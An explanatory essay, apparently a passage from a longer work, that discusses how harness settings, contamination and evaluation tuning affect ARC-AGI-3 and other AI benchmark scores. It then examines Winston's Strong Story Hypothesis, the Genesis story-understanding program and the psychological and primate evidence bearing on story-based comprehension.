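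The score depends on how few actions the player needs. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced version 3, treats this as a measure of learning, since someone who understands a game quickly wastes few moves. For each level, the baseline is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. The penalty for exceeding it is quadratic, so an agent that takes 40 actions against a baseline of 20 earns (20/40)², or a quarter of the credit. Later levels count for more. If five levels had weights of 1 to 5, an agent that matched the baseline on the first three and failed the last two would score 6/15, or 40%.

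The average person scores below 100% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and found that people can solve every game, but not everyone solved every level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the records of play that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

### One model, two scores

A harness is the software around a model during a test, and it controls what the model sees and remembers. The standard ARC-AGI-3 harness gives every company's model the same simple interface. The model can keep its own notes from move to move, but it loses the private reasoning behind each move. OpenAI found that the harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters.

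OpenAI changed both settings, keeping the model's reasoning between moves and summarising long records instead of cutting them. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI stood to benefit from this result, but ARC Prize found a larger effect when it ran its own test of Astra.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% on the semi-private games with the standard harness, at a cost of $26,098. With the "Provider Adapter", a harness that uses OpenAI's own memory features, the best score was 99.9%, at a cost of $18,817. The memory features mattered more than how long the model reasoned, since Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when ARC Prize set its reasoning effort to "none".

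Suppose two people had bet on whether an AI system would score at least 85% on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of 2026. Astra reached that score in September with the adapter, but fell more than 20 points short on the standard harness. Unless the resolution criteria named a harness, both people could claim to have won while agreeing on every measurement.

The choice can also change which model is ahead. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives standard scores from the results ARC Prize released on 4 December. The higher figure for Claude Fable 5.2 comes from ARC Prize's results list and was presumably obtained with the adapter.

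| Model | Standard harness | Provider's harness | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | ARC Prize |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | Faisal |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% | Faisal; ARC Prize |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | Faisal |

The standard harness is better for comparing companies' models, because they all play under the same conditions. ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to cope with this harness. The adapter seems fairer for comparing a machine with people, because the human testers could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier.

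ARC Prize also ran Astra in a third set-up, called PRO-LONG, where Astra could write and run programs. In one maze game with guards, Astra built separate tools for finding a route, fighting and predicting patrols. The human testers had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats the results as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

Comparing scores from different harnesses gives a false picture of progress. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. On that harness, the score rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra, which is still a very large increase for two models released about two months apart.

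With the adapter and maximum reasoning effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and ARC Prize accepts that it matched and surpassed people by this measure. But it cost more than people did. The best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one completed. *ARC-AGI-3* acknowledges that counting only actions was a choice, and that efficiency could also take account of time, computing or risk.

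Even so, ARC Prize wrote, "we are not claiming that it is AGI". The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and nothing in them happens by chance, whereas the real world is more complicated and open-ended. ARC Prize had already said when it launched version 3 that a perfect score would not be proof of AGI. Its stated purpose is to measure the remaining gap between AI and AGI, and it replaces each version as AI systems catch up.

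Faisal reports that the next version, planned for early 2027, will test whether machines can come up with new ideas. Ordinary people may also find that hard. If they do, a machine's failure will be weaker evidence of a gap between machines and people than a failure on the earlier versions was.

### How a pass can mislead

A system may have already seen a test's answers. The Barnett–Besiroglu bet excluded results from models that had trained on test questions, but it is hard to tell which models have. In 2024, a reader of the bet offer cited research in which models did worse on altered MATH problems, and called this significant evidence of contamination. Another reader replied that people who write such problems choose convenient numbers, so new numbers can make a problem harder for anyone, and that the researchers had not tried the altered versions on people. He also pointed to a new set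 of simpler school problems that the company Scale AI had carefully matched to an older set. GPT and Claude models did nearly as well on the new problems as on the old ones, while several other companies' models did noticeably worse.

New or hidden questions are the best protection against leaked answers, but an incomplete one. To test a commercial model on the semi-private games, ARC Prize normally has to send them to the developer's servers, where the developer could in principle record them. But entries in its competition run offline. In 2026 the winning entry for version 2 scored 91.25%, according to the winners' press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*. The best entry for version 3 scored 72.56%. These results make it unlikely that leaked answers explain most of the progress.

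Keeping questions hidden also does not stop a model from becoming familiar with the type of question. *ARC Prize 2025* describes a subtler problem: a model can absorb so much public material about a benchmark that it does better on that benchmark than on equally new puzzles of another kind. One sign was that Google's Gemini 3 used the benchmark's usual number code for colours in its reasoning, although nobody had given it the code.

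Developers can also tune the conditions of a test. The Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune that re-running an evaluation under different conditions until the score improves is "benchmaxxing". According to TNW, Fortune had found that OpenAI changed five figures in its Astra announcement after publication, although some of the changes favoured Anthropic's models. OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points between runs. If the typical variation is 3 points, the best of ten runs will on average be about 4.6 points above the true score. That is enough to reverse a close ranking but far too little to explain a jump from 7.8% to 62.7%.

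It helps to publish every run, as ARC Prize did when it listed Astra's score and cost at all six levels of reasoning effort. It also helps to have an outside check. ARC Prize has set up an independent academic panel to audit its testing, which is sensible because five leading AI companies sponsor ARC-AGI-3.

Some tests contain mistakes. APPS marks a program as correct if it passes a set of automatic checks, but Google DeepMind's work on its AlphaCode system showed that wrong programs could pass. A high score might therefore mean only that a model can write code that passes weak checks. An effective remedy is to add harder checks and have someone read a sample of the questions and answers before anyone relies on the score. Barnett did not examine MATH closely until after he had bet money on it.

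The hardest problem to fix is that any test samples only a small part of a broad ability. At its launch, Astra scored 61 on the Intelligence Index, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis compiles from many benchmarks. The model it replaced had the same score. According to TNW, Astra did better than its predecessor on long pieces of knowledge work but worse on banking support and scientific programming. Someone who looked only at ARC-AGI-3 would have expected a much broader improvement.

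Using many tests at once, as Metaculus does, makes it less likely that a system will pass by luck or because it is specialised. This helps less if the tests are all alike, since ten exams taken on a computer don't test whether a system can cook. Human judges can follow up a suspicious answer or try something the developers did not expect, which is why Marcus and Brundage gave their panel wide discretion. But the judges who mistook GPT-4.5 for a person had only five minutes, and a panel would need far longer with a system to tell competence from a convincing manner.

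## What is the Strong Story Hypothesis, and how did Winston model it?

Marcus's 2022 challenge and his bet with Brundage both begin with a film and a novel. Patrick Winston, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), believed that the ability to follow stories sets human intelligence apart, an idea he called the Strong Story Hypothesis. To explore it, he and his students built Genesis, a program that infers some of what a short story leaves unsaid.

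### Why are people smarter than other primates?

By 2011, engineers had built machines that beat skilled adults at chess and at the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, but no machine had the common sense of a child. In *The Strong Story Hypothesis and the Directed Perception Hypothesis* (2011), Winston argued that AI lacked an approach centred on what makes humans different from other primates and from earlier humans.

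Winston took his first clue from the palaeoanthropologist Ian Tattersall. In Tattersall's account, humans had fairly modern bodies for about 100,000 years but did little more than make simple stone tools and use fire. Some 50,000 to 70,000 years ago, they began to think in symbols, and then to make seashell jewellery, figurines and cave paintings. Tattersall thought the change was sudden, probably an evolutionary accident in a small population in southern Africa, and that it unlocked abilities that had evolved for other reasons.

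The second clue came from the linguist Noam Chomsky, who suggested that only humans can combine two concepts into a third, without limit and without changing the original two. Linguists call this operation "merge". For example, someone who can think "the king is dead" can put that thought inside another, "Macduff knows that the king is dead", and put that inside a third.

Winston added that merge allowed people to describe events, and that they began to string these descriptions into stories. They learned to move backward and forward through a remembered story to explain what had happened and predict what would happen next. Eventually they could combine old stories into new ones about things nobody had witnessed, and Winston thought imagination came from this ability. His hypothesis is that the mechanisms that allow people to "tell, understand, and recombine stories" separate human intelligence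 from that of other primates.

In support, he pointed out that education is full of stories, from fairy tales and history lessons to the cases that students of law, medicine and business study. He even counted following a recipe as a special case of understanding a story. These examples are good evidence that stories matter to people, but weaker evidence that stories explain the gap between people and other primates, since education also relies on practice, pictures and sums. The archaeological clue has a similar weakness, because a drilled seashell suggests that its maker used symbols but not that she told stories.

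Winston uses "story" to mean much more than a tale. Winston and Holmes (2018), in *The Genesis Enterprise*, define an inner story as a collection of symbolic descriptions in the mind, connected by such things as cause, time, or one event making another possible. It doesn't need a beginning, middle and end, or a point. They accept that rats remember useful sequences but do not count these as inner stories, because they believe rats lack a language of thought in which to describe events. The hypothesis is therefore partly true by definition, and the part left to test is whether other primates lack such a language.

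### Inner language and directed perception

In *The Right Way*, Winston (2012) made this prerequisite a separate hypothesis, the Inner Language Hypothesis. It holds that people use a symbolic inner language to build descriptions of situations and events that are far beyond the reach of other primates. This inner language is separate from spoken languages such as English. Winston thought it developed before speech, since creatures without thoughts to share would gain nothing from speaking.

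Winston's Directed Perception Hypothesis is that people acquire common sense by directing their senses, especially vision, at real or imagined events and observing what happens. People need a great deal of common sense to understand a story, but nobody tells them most of it and few would think to write it down. For example, when people are asked whether John touched Mary when he kissed her, they picture the kiss and see that he did. They can then store the answer as a rule, so they don't have to picture it again.

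Winston also had an example from his own life. A friend helping him install a table saw told him never to wear gloves when using it. The advice puzzled him until he imagined a glove catching in the blade. He had never seen or heard of such an accident, but he needed no further explanation or practice to remember it.

The three hypotheses fit together because the inner language both builds the stories and directs the senses to supply the common sense that the stories need. Winston thought each part had limited value without the others. A system that understood stories but had no connection to perception would only shuffle symbols, and would depend too heavily on what people had told it. A system with good perception but no stories could react to events but not link them, explain them or predict what came next. He added a fourth claim, the Social Animal Hypothesis, that living with others makes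 all these abilities more valuable.

Genesis mainly covers the part about stories. A separate program, Rao's Visio-Spatial Reasoning System, recognised actions such as jumping and giving, and answered common-sense questions that Genesis sent it.

### Does all comprehension consist in making stories?

The Strong Story Hypothesis is about a difference between species. In the same 2011 paper, Winston also made the broader claim that understanding stories is "the centrally important foundation for all human thinking". A still stronger claim is that comprehension consists entirely of building a coherent story from separate pieces of information.

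This last claim appears in a reader's comment under Marcus's 2022 letter to Musk. The reader wrote that comprehension happens when the mind connects separate pieces of information, and that "we are making up stories for ourselves" to make sense of what we perceive. In the reader's view, Marcus's comprehension challenge, the film test, applies the Strong Story Hypothesis to AI because it tests whether a machine can understand its input by creating a narrative that makes sense. The reader also suggested replacing Marcus's five tests with one, in which a machine reads a few pages of a comic book and explains the plot, the characters' motives and the jokes.

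Marcus does not mention Winston in his letter, so the link between the comprehension challenge and the Strong Story Hypothesis is the reader's inference. The challenge doesn't depend on the hypothesis, because someone could think that explaining a film is a good test of a machine without having any theory of how people do it.

The reader's claim also doesn't follow from Winston's. Even if only humans can make stories, people might understand many things, such as a map, a facial expression or the fact that seven is more than five, without making a story. Conversely, if all comprehension consists in making stories, chimpanzees might make simple ones too, and something else would have to distinguish us from them.

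Winston's example of the kiss is a problem for the stronger claim. People know that John touched Mary because they can picture the scene, and picturing a single moment hardly requires a story. A defender could reply that the picture connects an action with its consequence, which is enough for an inner story as Winston and Holmes define it. But the more kinds of connection count as a story, the weaker the claim becomes. If any set of connected descriptions counts, "comprehension is making stories" comes close to "comprehension is connecting things", which few people would dispute.

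### Turning a play into relations

Winston wanted to understand how people understand, and he built Genesis because he thought the best way to test an account of this was to build it. Its best-known example is a summary of Shakespeare's *Macbeth*, which Winston and his students rewrote several times. The 2011 version has fewer than twenty sentences. Duncan is the king, Macbeth is his successor, and Macduff is Duncan's friend. Lady Macbeth persuades her husband to want to become king, and he murders Duncan. She kills herself, and Macduff fights and kills Macbeth.

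Genesis first passes each sentence to START, a program that Boris Katz developed at MIT over some 25 years. START breaks simple English into relations between things. From "Macbeth murders Duncan", Genesis gets an action (murder), the person who does it (Macbeth) and the person it happens to (Duncan). From other sentences it gets a job ("Duncan was the king"), a social relation ("Lady Macbeth was Macbeth's wife") or a goal ("Macbeth wanted to become the king").

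The program also looks up each thing in WordNet, a database that sorts words into classes. WordNet lists a hawk both as a bird of prey and as a person who favours war. These classes help Genesis interpret words with several uses. Winston and Holmes give the example of "Peter killed Paul with Mary" and "Peter killed Paul with a wrench", which have the same structure. One rule in Genesis interprets a living thing as an accomplice, and another interprets a manufactured object as a weapon.

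### Adding what the text leaves out

Next, Genesis applies common-sense rules, which the researchers write in plain English. One rule is that if X kills Y, Y becomes dead. Genesis uses it to add that Duncan is dead after Macbeth murders him, which the summary leaves out because any reader would know it. Another rule is that when a king dies, his successor becomes king. The 2011 summary leaves out that Macbeth became king, but Genesis infers this from the facts that Duncan was king, Macbeth was his successor and Duncan is dead.

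These are deduction rules, which apply whenever their conditions hold. They are not enough, because human actions rarely follow with such certainty. Macbeth's wish to be king does not guarantee that he will murder Duncan, but once he has done so, the wish is a sensible explanation. Genesis therefore also has explanation rules, marked by the word "may". An explanation rule connects two events already in the story, and only if the second has no known cause. In *The Genesis Story Understanding and Story Telling System*, Winston (2014) uses Duncan's murder as an example. Neither the summary nor any deduction rule supplies a reason for the murder, so an explanation rule connects it to the facts that Macbeth wants to be king, Duncan is king, and Macbeth is Duncan's successor.

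By 2018 Genesis had seven kinds of rule.

| Kind | Example | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | If X kills Y, Y becomes dead | Adds a conclusion whenever the conditions hold |
| Explanation | If X angers Y, Y may kill X | Connects two events already in the story |
| Proximity | X becomes rich; Z becomes angry | Connects two events if one comes straight after the other |
| Abduction | If X murders Y, X must be insane | Adds a cause that the story does not mention |
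| Presumption | X can be greedy because X is evil | Also adds an assumed cause |
| Enablement | Having a knife enables X to stab Y | Adds something that must have been true for the event to happen |
| Censor | If X becomes dead, X cannot become unhappy | Blocks a conclusion that another rule would add |

When an event has no stated cause, Genesis tries the rules in a fixed order. It looks first for an explanation among the events it already has, then for an event immediately beforehand. If both fail, it assumes an unstated cause. Winston and Holmes point out that the proximity rule is a logical error, since one event can follow another without being caused by it. They included it because people make the same assumption when they read. If John becomes rich and George becomes angry in the next sentence, most readers connect the two. They are less likely to if several sentences about sunshine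 and birdsong come in between.

Winston calls the result an elaboration graph, a network in which each event is a box and each connection is a line. For the *Macbeth* summary they used in 2018, Winston and Holmes count 88 elements that the text supplied, 36 deductions and 4 explanations.

### Finding revenge

Genesis finds revenge in the summary, even though the word does not appear there, by searching the graph for a pattern. Winston defines revenge as X harming Y, which leads to Y harming X. "Leads to" allows any number of steps in between, so the program starts from each harm and follows the connections outward until it reaches a harm in the opposite direction or runs out of connections.

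Here is the whole chain for Macduff, using the 2011 summary and the rules that Winston and Holmes describe.

| | Element | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Macbeth murders Duncan | The summary |
| 2 | Macbeth harms Duncan | Deduction from 1: killing people harms them |
| 3 | Duncan is Macduff's friend | The summary |
| 4 | Macbeth harms Macduff | Deduction from 2 and 3: harming people also harms their friends |
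| 5 | Macbeth angers Macduff | Deduction from 4: harming people angers them |
| 6 | Macduff kills Macbeth, because of 5 | The summary gives the killing; an explanation rule supplies the reason |
| 7 | Macduff harms Macbeth | Deduction from 6: killing people harms them |

The chain matches the pattern because Macbeth harms Macduff in line 4, which leads through anger and killing to Macduff harming Macbeth in line 7. Only three of the facts in the chain come from the summary.

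The chain depends heavily on the explanation rule in line 6. At first Genesis did not find revenge in *Macbeth*, which puzzled the researchers until they saw that nothing connected Macduff's anger to the killing. They added the rule that a person may kill someone who angers them, and the program then found revenge. The result shows that a short list of rules is enough to reach a human reader's conclusion, but not that Genesis could have reached it unaided, since the researchers knew the right answer and adjusted the rules until the program produced it.

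Genesis had the opposite problem with Pyrrhic victories, successes in which the winner loses too much. It found too many of them because the original pattern required only that someone be happy and then suffer harm. The researchers changed "harms" to "incapacitates" so that a minor setback would no longer count.

A better sign is that the same rules and patterns worked on a very different story. In 2007, Estonia moved a war memorial, which offended Russia, and somebody attacked Estonia's computer networks. Given a summary of these events, Genesis again found revenge, this time between countries. It also looked up the two harms in each story on political scientists' conflict scale, and classed the revenge in *Macbeth* as tit-for-tat and the cyberattack as an escalation.

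The Estonian example also shows the danger of treating a coherent story as a true one. In Winston's 2011 summary, "someone" attacked the networks, but in the finished graph the attacker is Russia. The program apparently inferred this from Russia's motive for revenge, since Russia was angry with Estonia and wanted to damage something that Estonia valued. Winston was more careful and wrote of an "alleged" Russian attack.

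### A question and its answer

Winston lists "Why did Macduff kill Macbeth?" among the questions that anyone can answer after reading the summary of *Macbeth*, although the summary doesn't contain the answer. Winston and Holmes demonstrate this ability on a crime story loosely based on the play, because readers of the original summary kept wondering whether it was fair to Shakespeare. In the new story, Fabiano (Macbeth) murders the godfather, Vito, and later the wife of Michael (Macduff). Michael returns from Italy and kills Fabiano.

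When asked why Michael killed Fabiano, Genesis gives two answers. The first, based on a single connection in the graph, is that Michael probably did it because Fabiano angered him. The second, based on the patterns, is that the killing is part of revenge, a Pyrrhic victory and a mistake that led to harm. The crime story mentions neither anger nor revenge, so both answers depend on what the program added.

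The rules can also produce odd conclusions. In the graph for the crime story, Fabiano angers Vito by murdering him, and Fabiano's wife Maria angers herself by committing suicide. The censor rule stops the dead from becoming unhappy, but evidently not from becoming angry. People would hardly notice this gap in their own common sense, because they would never draw such conclusions.

### Reading from different points of view

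Readers often disagree about what the same events mean, and Genesis can reproduce some of these disagreements. If the researchers add the sentence "Estonia is my ally" to the story of the cyberattack, the program labels the Russian action "aggression of a bully". If they add "Russia is my ally", it labels the same action "teaching a lesson". In both patterns, harm by one side leads to harm in return, and the label depends on which side is the reader's ally.

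Cultural assumptions work in a similar way. Winston had one version of Genesis attribute Macduff's killing of Macbeth to Macduff's circumstances, and another attribute it to insanity. He based the two versions on research by the psychologists Michael Morris and Kaiping Peng, who found that Chinese readers tended to attribute violence to circumstances, while American readers tended to attribute it to character.

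Winston and Holmes took a harder case from the same research. Lu, a Chinese student in America, shoots his adviser and a fellow student called Shan, then himself. Morris and Peng had asked Chinese and American graduate students to rate how far various factors contributed to the murders, with 1 meaning "not a cause". The Chinese students gave films and television that glorify violent revenge an average rating of 3.6, while the Americans gave them 1.5.

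Winston and Holmes then asked Genesis whether Lu had killed Shan because America glorifies violence. Nothing in the story suggested this. The version that modelled a Chinese reader had a stored belief that America glorifies violence, and the question prompted it to add that belief to the story. It then found a path from the belief to the murder and answered yes. The version that modelled an American had no such belief and found no path.

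The exercise gives a precise account of how two people could read the same words, reason in the same way and come to different conclusions. It also shows how a question can change someone's understanding of a story they have already read. Because the researchers wrote the readers' beliefs into the program, the exercise doesn't show what any particular Chinese or American reader would think.

### Anticipating, summarising and persuading

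Genesis can warn of trouble because, when a pattern requires one harm to lead to another, the first harm is a sign that the second may follow. Partway through the crime story, the program flags four patterns that might be developing. Revenge is the most prominent because the story already contains so many harms that someone might avenge.

Genesis summarises a story by picking a central pattern and leaving out everything unconnected with it. This reduced the story of Lu from 42 elements to 13. To persuade, the program chooses sentences for their effect on the reader. To make the woodcutter likable in one retelling of *Hansel and Gretel*, it emphasised sentences in which he behaved well and removed those that would make people dislike him.

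Several other abilities use the same graph:

- **Asking "what if".** In one story George shoots Alex, his wife's lover, after Alex brandishes a knife, and Genesis finds self-defence. With the knife removed, it finds spiteful violence.
- **Keeping track of who knows what.** In a version of *Les Misérables*, Inspector Javert is absent when Jean Valjean repents. Genesis works out that Javert still considers him a criminal and that Valjean does not.
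- **Comparing stories.** Genesis lined up the beginning of an Arab–Israeli war with the Tet Offensive in Vietnam. In both, intelligence officers saw the enemy preparing, judged that it would lose and knew it would lose, and wrongly concluded that it would not attack.
- **Making new stories.** Matthew Fay's program, built on Genesis, combined fragments of old stories. It also retold *Hansel and Gretel* without Gretel, in which case the witch eats Hansel and his father kills himself.

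Of the group's programs, Fay's came closest to modelling the "recombine" part of the hypothesis. Its retelling is logical and rather grim, but it shows only modest imagination because it follows the original closely until the point where Gretel would have stepped in.

Winston and Holmes also tried to support the broader claim that stories are the foundation of all thinking. They built a problem solver whose knowledge consists of tiny stories in English, reversing most researchers' assumption that people use their general ability to solve problems when they work out a story. To mix a martini, for instance, the program follows a sequence of steps such as pouring gin into a glass, and pouring has its own steps. This shows that one can write a plan as a story. It is weaker evidence that people think this way, because many of the researchers Winston and Holmes cite describe following a story as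 carrying out a plan, and that description works equally well.

### The limits of Genesis

Genesis handles stories of up to about 100 simple sentences, which the researchers had to rewrite in English that START could process. They prepared about 1,000 stories, most of them a few sentences long. Genesis cannot read even a page of an ordinary novel. Winston and Holmes call their results illustrations and reserve the word "demonstration" for a system that can handle stories people have written for other people.

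The person who rewrites a story for Genesis does some of the interpretation. The longer *Macbeth* summary includes the sentence "Macbeth's murdering Duncan leads to Macduff's fleeing to England", a connection that the play leaves to the audience. Whoever wrote the summary had already understood the play, decided which events were important and stated some of the causes. The number of connections that Genesis finds by itself therefore depends on how much the writer leaves out, as Winston and Holmes acknowledge. In *Hansel and Gretel*, the text supplied 210 elements, and the program added 28 deductions and no explanations.

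People also wrote the rules. In 2011 Genesis had about two dozen common-sense rules and a dozen patterns, and by 2018 it had about 100 rules and a few dozen patterns. Winston was pleasantly surprised that such a small number could produce believable results. Critics often complained that Genesis should learn its knowledge instead. Winston and Holmes had mixed feelings about this, since people learn many things by being told, but they agreed that Genesis should also discover rules for itself.

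Importing common sense into Genesis from elsewhere did not help much. Zhutian Yang, who worked with Winston, looked up "kill" in ConceptNet, a large collection of everyday knowledge from volunteers. She found about 100 possible rules and could use about half. Only five were deduction rules, and these roughly repeated what Genesis already had. Adding the whole set made no important difference to the test stories. ConceptNet also listed 43 causes of anger, including fishing, but not the rule Genesis uses constantly, that harming people angers them. Volunteers presumably don't think to write down something so obvious. This fits Winston's view that much of common sense is never written down, although Genesis mostly got its common sense from written rules.

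The biggest weakness is that Winston and Holmes did not formally evaluate how often Genesis understood new stories correctly. They argued that public test sets would make sense only when other systems had a similar range of abilities, and that competing for high scores would encourage tricks that reveal nothing about people. The second concern is reasonable, because developers have often tuned systems to benchmarks. But Winston and Holmes could have tested their account of human understanding without a contest by asking outsiders to write simple stories, running Genesis on them without changing it, and comparing its answers with those of human readers.

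To stop themselves from explaining too much, Winston and Holmes added a mechanism only if Genesis needed it to do something that people do instinctively or quickly. This rule keeps the program simple, but it doesn't solve the problem. They report that new stories sometimes required a new capability and that none had stopped their progress. If the researchers may extend the program whenever it fails, success on the stories they have already used is a weak test.

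Genesis could not have attempted Marcus's comprehension challenge, because it could not watch a film or read an unedited novel. Its symbols also had no connection to the physical world. Winston and Holmes compared it to the Wright brothers' first aeroplane, a prototype meant to show that an approach could work. Genesis shows that a few kinds of rule and a search for patterns can yield conclusions about motive and revenge from a simple text, but not that human brains use the same method or that other primates lack it.

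### The work Winston left unfinished

Winston died in 2019, not long after he and Holmes published their report. They had been working on a robot that could tell the story of what it saw and did, which would have tied Genesis's symbols to perception. They had begun to study how a program could learn by asking questions, which they imagined volunteers answering over the internet. They also planned to give Genesis a model of its own problem-solving so that it could explain its reasoning as a story.

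In the report, Winston and Holmes resisted the idea that the best route to story understanding was to train a huge neural network, with billions of parameters, on a vast number of examples, which is the approach that produced today's language models. They accepted that such systems could be useful but thought they would reveal little about how people understand stories. They also believed that no neural network could have humanlike intelligence without something equivalent to a layer of symbols.

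A language model could still supply what Genesis most obviously lacked by rewriting ordinary prose as simple sentences and suggesting common-sense rules. Genesis would then build the graph and search it for patterns. People could inspect each connection in the graph, which is hard to do inside a neural network. But it would be hard to tell which part had understood the story, because a model that turned a chapter of a novel into a list of the important events and their causes would already have done much of the work that Winston's students did by hand. To find out whether Genesis added anything, researchers would have to compare the combined system with the language model alone, on stories new to both.

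If the language model did just as well alone, the Strong Story Hypothesis could still be true, since it is about how people differ from other primates. But the result would be evidence against the view that a machine needs explicit rules and patterns like those in Genesis to understand a story. The model might still have built something like an inner story in another form.

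## Does the evidence support the story view of comprehension?

Winston's hypothesis compares species, so supporting it requires evidence that people can do something with stories that other primates can't. The narrative view of comprehension is about what happens in a person's mind when she understands something, so experiments on readers are a natural way to test it.

### The blue wall experiments

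In a 2010 MIT lecture (MIT OpenCourseWare, *Lecture 19*), Winston supported his hypothesis with what he called the most important series of experiments ever done in cognitive psychology. The experiments test how animals and people find a hidden object after losing their bearings.

An experimenter hides food in one corner of a rectangular white box while a rat watches, then turns the rat around until it is disoriented. The rat searches the correct corner and the diagonally opposite one about equally often, because both have, for example, a long wall on the left and a short one on the right. Even when a blue wall at one end distinguishes the two corners, the rat still divides its searches between them. Children under two do the same in a small room, while adults go to the correct corner.

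*Sources of Flexibility in Human Cognition* (Hermer-Vazquez, Spelke and Katsnelson, 1999) tested whether adults succeed because language lets them combine a direction with a colour, as in "left of the blue wall". Sixteen students watched an experimenter hide keys in a room about 1.9 by 1.2 metres, closed their eyes, turned round at least ten times and pointed to where they thought the keys were. When they had no other task, they used the blue wall and were usually right. When they had to repeat a recording of newspaper articles word by word at the same time (verbal shadowing), they used the room's shape but ignored the colour, as rats do.

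To test whether any demanding task would have this effect, another group clapped along to a changing rhythm. These students were less accurate than when they had no second task, but much more accurate than those who repeated speech. In a separate test, other students looked for a letter on a screen while following a rhythm, either by tapping or by repeating the syllable "na". Following the rhythm was at least as distracting as repeating speech.

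The students who repeated speech had also noticed the colour. When the experimenters hid a sticker behind one of two walls and carried both walls outside, students repeating speech reliably picked the wall of the right colour. They could remember colour and shape separately but had trouble combining them.

Winston told his class that verbal shadowing had reduced a volunteer's intelligence "to that of a rat". He concluded that people need language to combine elements into descriptions, and thus stories. He also stated his hypothesis more strongly than in his later papers. The weak version, he said, was that stories are important, and the strong version was that "this is all there is". Winston does not cite the experiments in his 2011 paper, so his published argument doesn't depend on them.

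### Attempts to repeat the result

The experimenters in 1999 told the students only that they would see something happen and should try to notice it. Ratliff and Newcombe (2005), in *Human Spatial Reorientation using Dual Task Paradigms*, gave 19 students the same vague instructions, and told another 19 exactly what the task was and gave them one practice trial. Verbal shadowing made the first group worse at using the blue wall, although they still used it more than chance would predict. Shadowing made no significant difference to the second group.

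Ratliff and Newcombe tried a second task that was mainly spatial. Students pictured a block letter and went round its ten corners in their minds, saying "yes" if a corner was at the top or bottom and "no" if it wasn't. This interfered with finding the keys even more than repeating speech did. *Is language necessary for human spatial reorientation?* (Ratliff and Newcombe, 2008) reports a fuller set of experiments, in which neither task stopped adults from using the wall in a larger room.

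If words and grammar do the combining, repeating meaningful prose should do more harm than repeating nonsense. Bek, Blades and colleagues (2009), in *Linguistic Processes in Visuospatial Representation*, compared the two and found no sign of this. Their 24 students were, if anything, slightly less accurate while repeating nonsense syllables. Bek and colleagues also stress that accuracy in both conditions was above the 25% expected from guessing among four corners. That comparison is less informative, because someone using only the room's shape would be right half the time.

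A later paper, *Dual-Task Interference in Spatial Reorientation*, reports that repeating prose disrupted performance only when the instructions were unclear and there was distracting visual information. The original effect therefore seems real but sensitive to experimental conditions.

The comparison with other species has also changed since 1999. Ratliff and Newcombe cite experiments in which chickens, pigeons, fish and monkeys combined a room's shape with a landmark. Children between 17 and 24 months old, few of whom could have said "left of the blue wall", also used a coloured wall when the room had four times the floor area. They did so without the extensive training that animals in such experiments usually get.

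Hyde (2010), however, describes a deaf 13-year-old who had had very little language since infancy. The child navigated well using either the shape of a space or a landmark but did badly when a task required both, as one would expect if language were necessary for combining the two. But this was only one child, whose upbringing had been unusual in many ways. Taken together, the studies suggest that language helps people combine such information, especially when they don't know what they will need to remember, but isn't essential.

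Even a perfect replication would have supported Winston only indirectly. "Left of the blue wall" describes a place rather than an event. The experiments test whether language combines concepts, which is relevant to Winston's claim about an inner language, but not whether people or rats can follow a story.

### Reasoning without words

Studying people with severe aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain damage, is another way to find out which kinds of thinking depend on language. In *Agrammatic but Numerate*, Varley, Klessinger and colleagues (2005) tested three men who could no longer use grammar to work out who did what to whom in a sentence. They could not reliably tell a sentence in which a man kills a lion from one in which the lion kills the man. But they could still do arithmetic in which order matters, such as 5 − 10 and 10 − 5, and calculations with brackets.

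An earlier case involves reasoning closer to what understanding a story requires. *Evidence for Cognition without Grammar* (Varley and Siegal, 2000) described a man with severe aphasia who could reason about causes and about what someone with a false belief would expect. A reader of *Macbeth* needs both abilities, and this man kept them after losing most of his grammar.

Winston and Holmes discuss similar evidence that people who have lost their language can still play chess. They suggest that these people's inner language and understanding of stories are mostly intact, and that the damage is to the brain mechanisms that translate between the inner language and English. This is a reasonable reply, but it weakens the argument from the blue wall, because if the inner language can work without English, keeping someone's English busy should not prevent them from combining a colour with a direction.

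Winston could answer that verbal shadowing also occupies the inner language, because people partly understand what they repeat. If so, repeating nonsense syllables should impair performance much less than repeating prose, but Bek and colleagues found that it didn't.

The evidence from aphasia is also limited, because these patients had used language for decades before their strokes and may have needed it to develop abilities that they later kept without it. Their cases show that an adult can reason about causes and beliefs with very little grammar, but not that someone who had never had a language could learn to do so.

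### What apes can follow

Chimpanzees and bonobos can follow a short film. Kano and Hirata (2015, *Great Apes Make Anticipatory Looks Based on Long-Term Memory of Single Events*) showed them a film in which someone in an ape costume burst out of one of two doors and attacked a person. When the apes saw the film again the next day, they looked at that door before it opened.

In a second film, the person picked up one of two objects and hit the attacker with it. The researchers swapped the objects' positions for the next day's showing, and the apes looked towards the object the person had used. After a single viewing, they had remembered which object the person used, as well as where to look.

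Apes also seem to take account of what a character knows. Krupenye, Kano and colleagues (2016), in *Great Apes Anticipate That Other Individuals Will Act According to False Beliefs*, showed them films in which an object moved while a character wasn't watching. Of the apes that looked at either hiding place, most looked first at the one where the character would wrongly expect the object to be. They may have understood the false belief or used a simpler rule, such as that people search where they last saw something.

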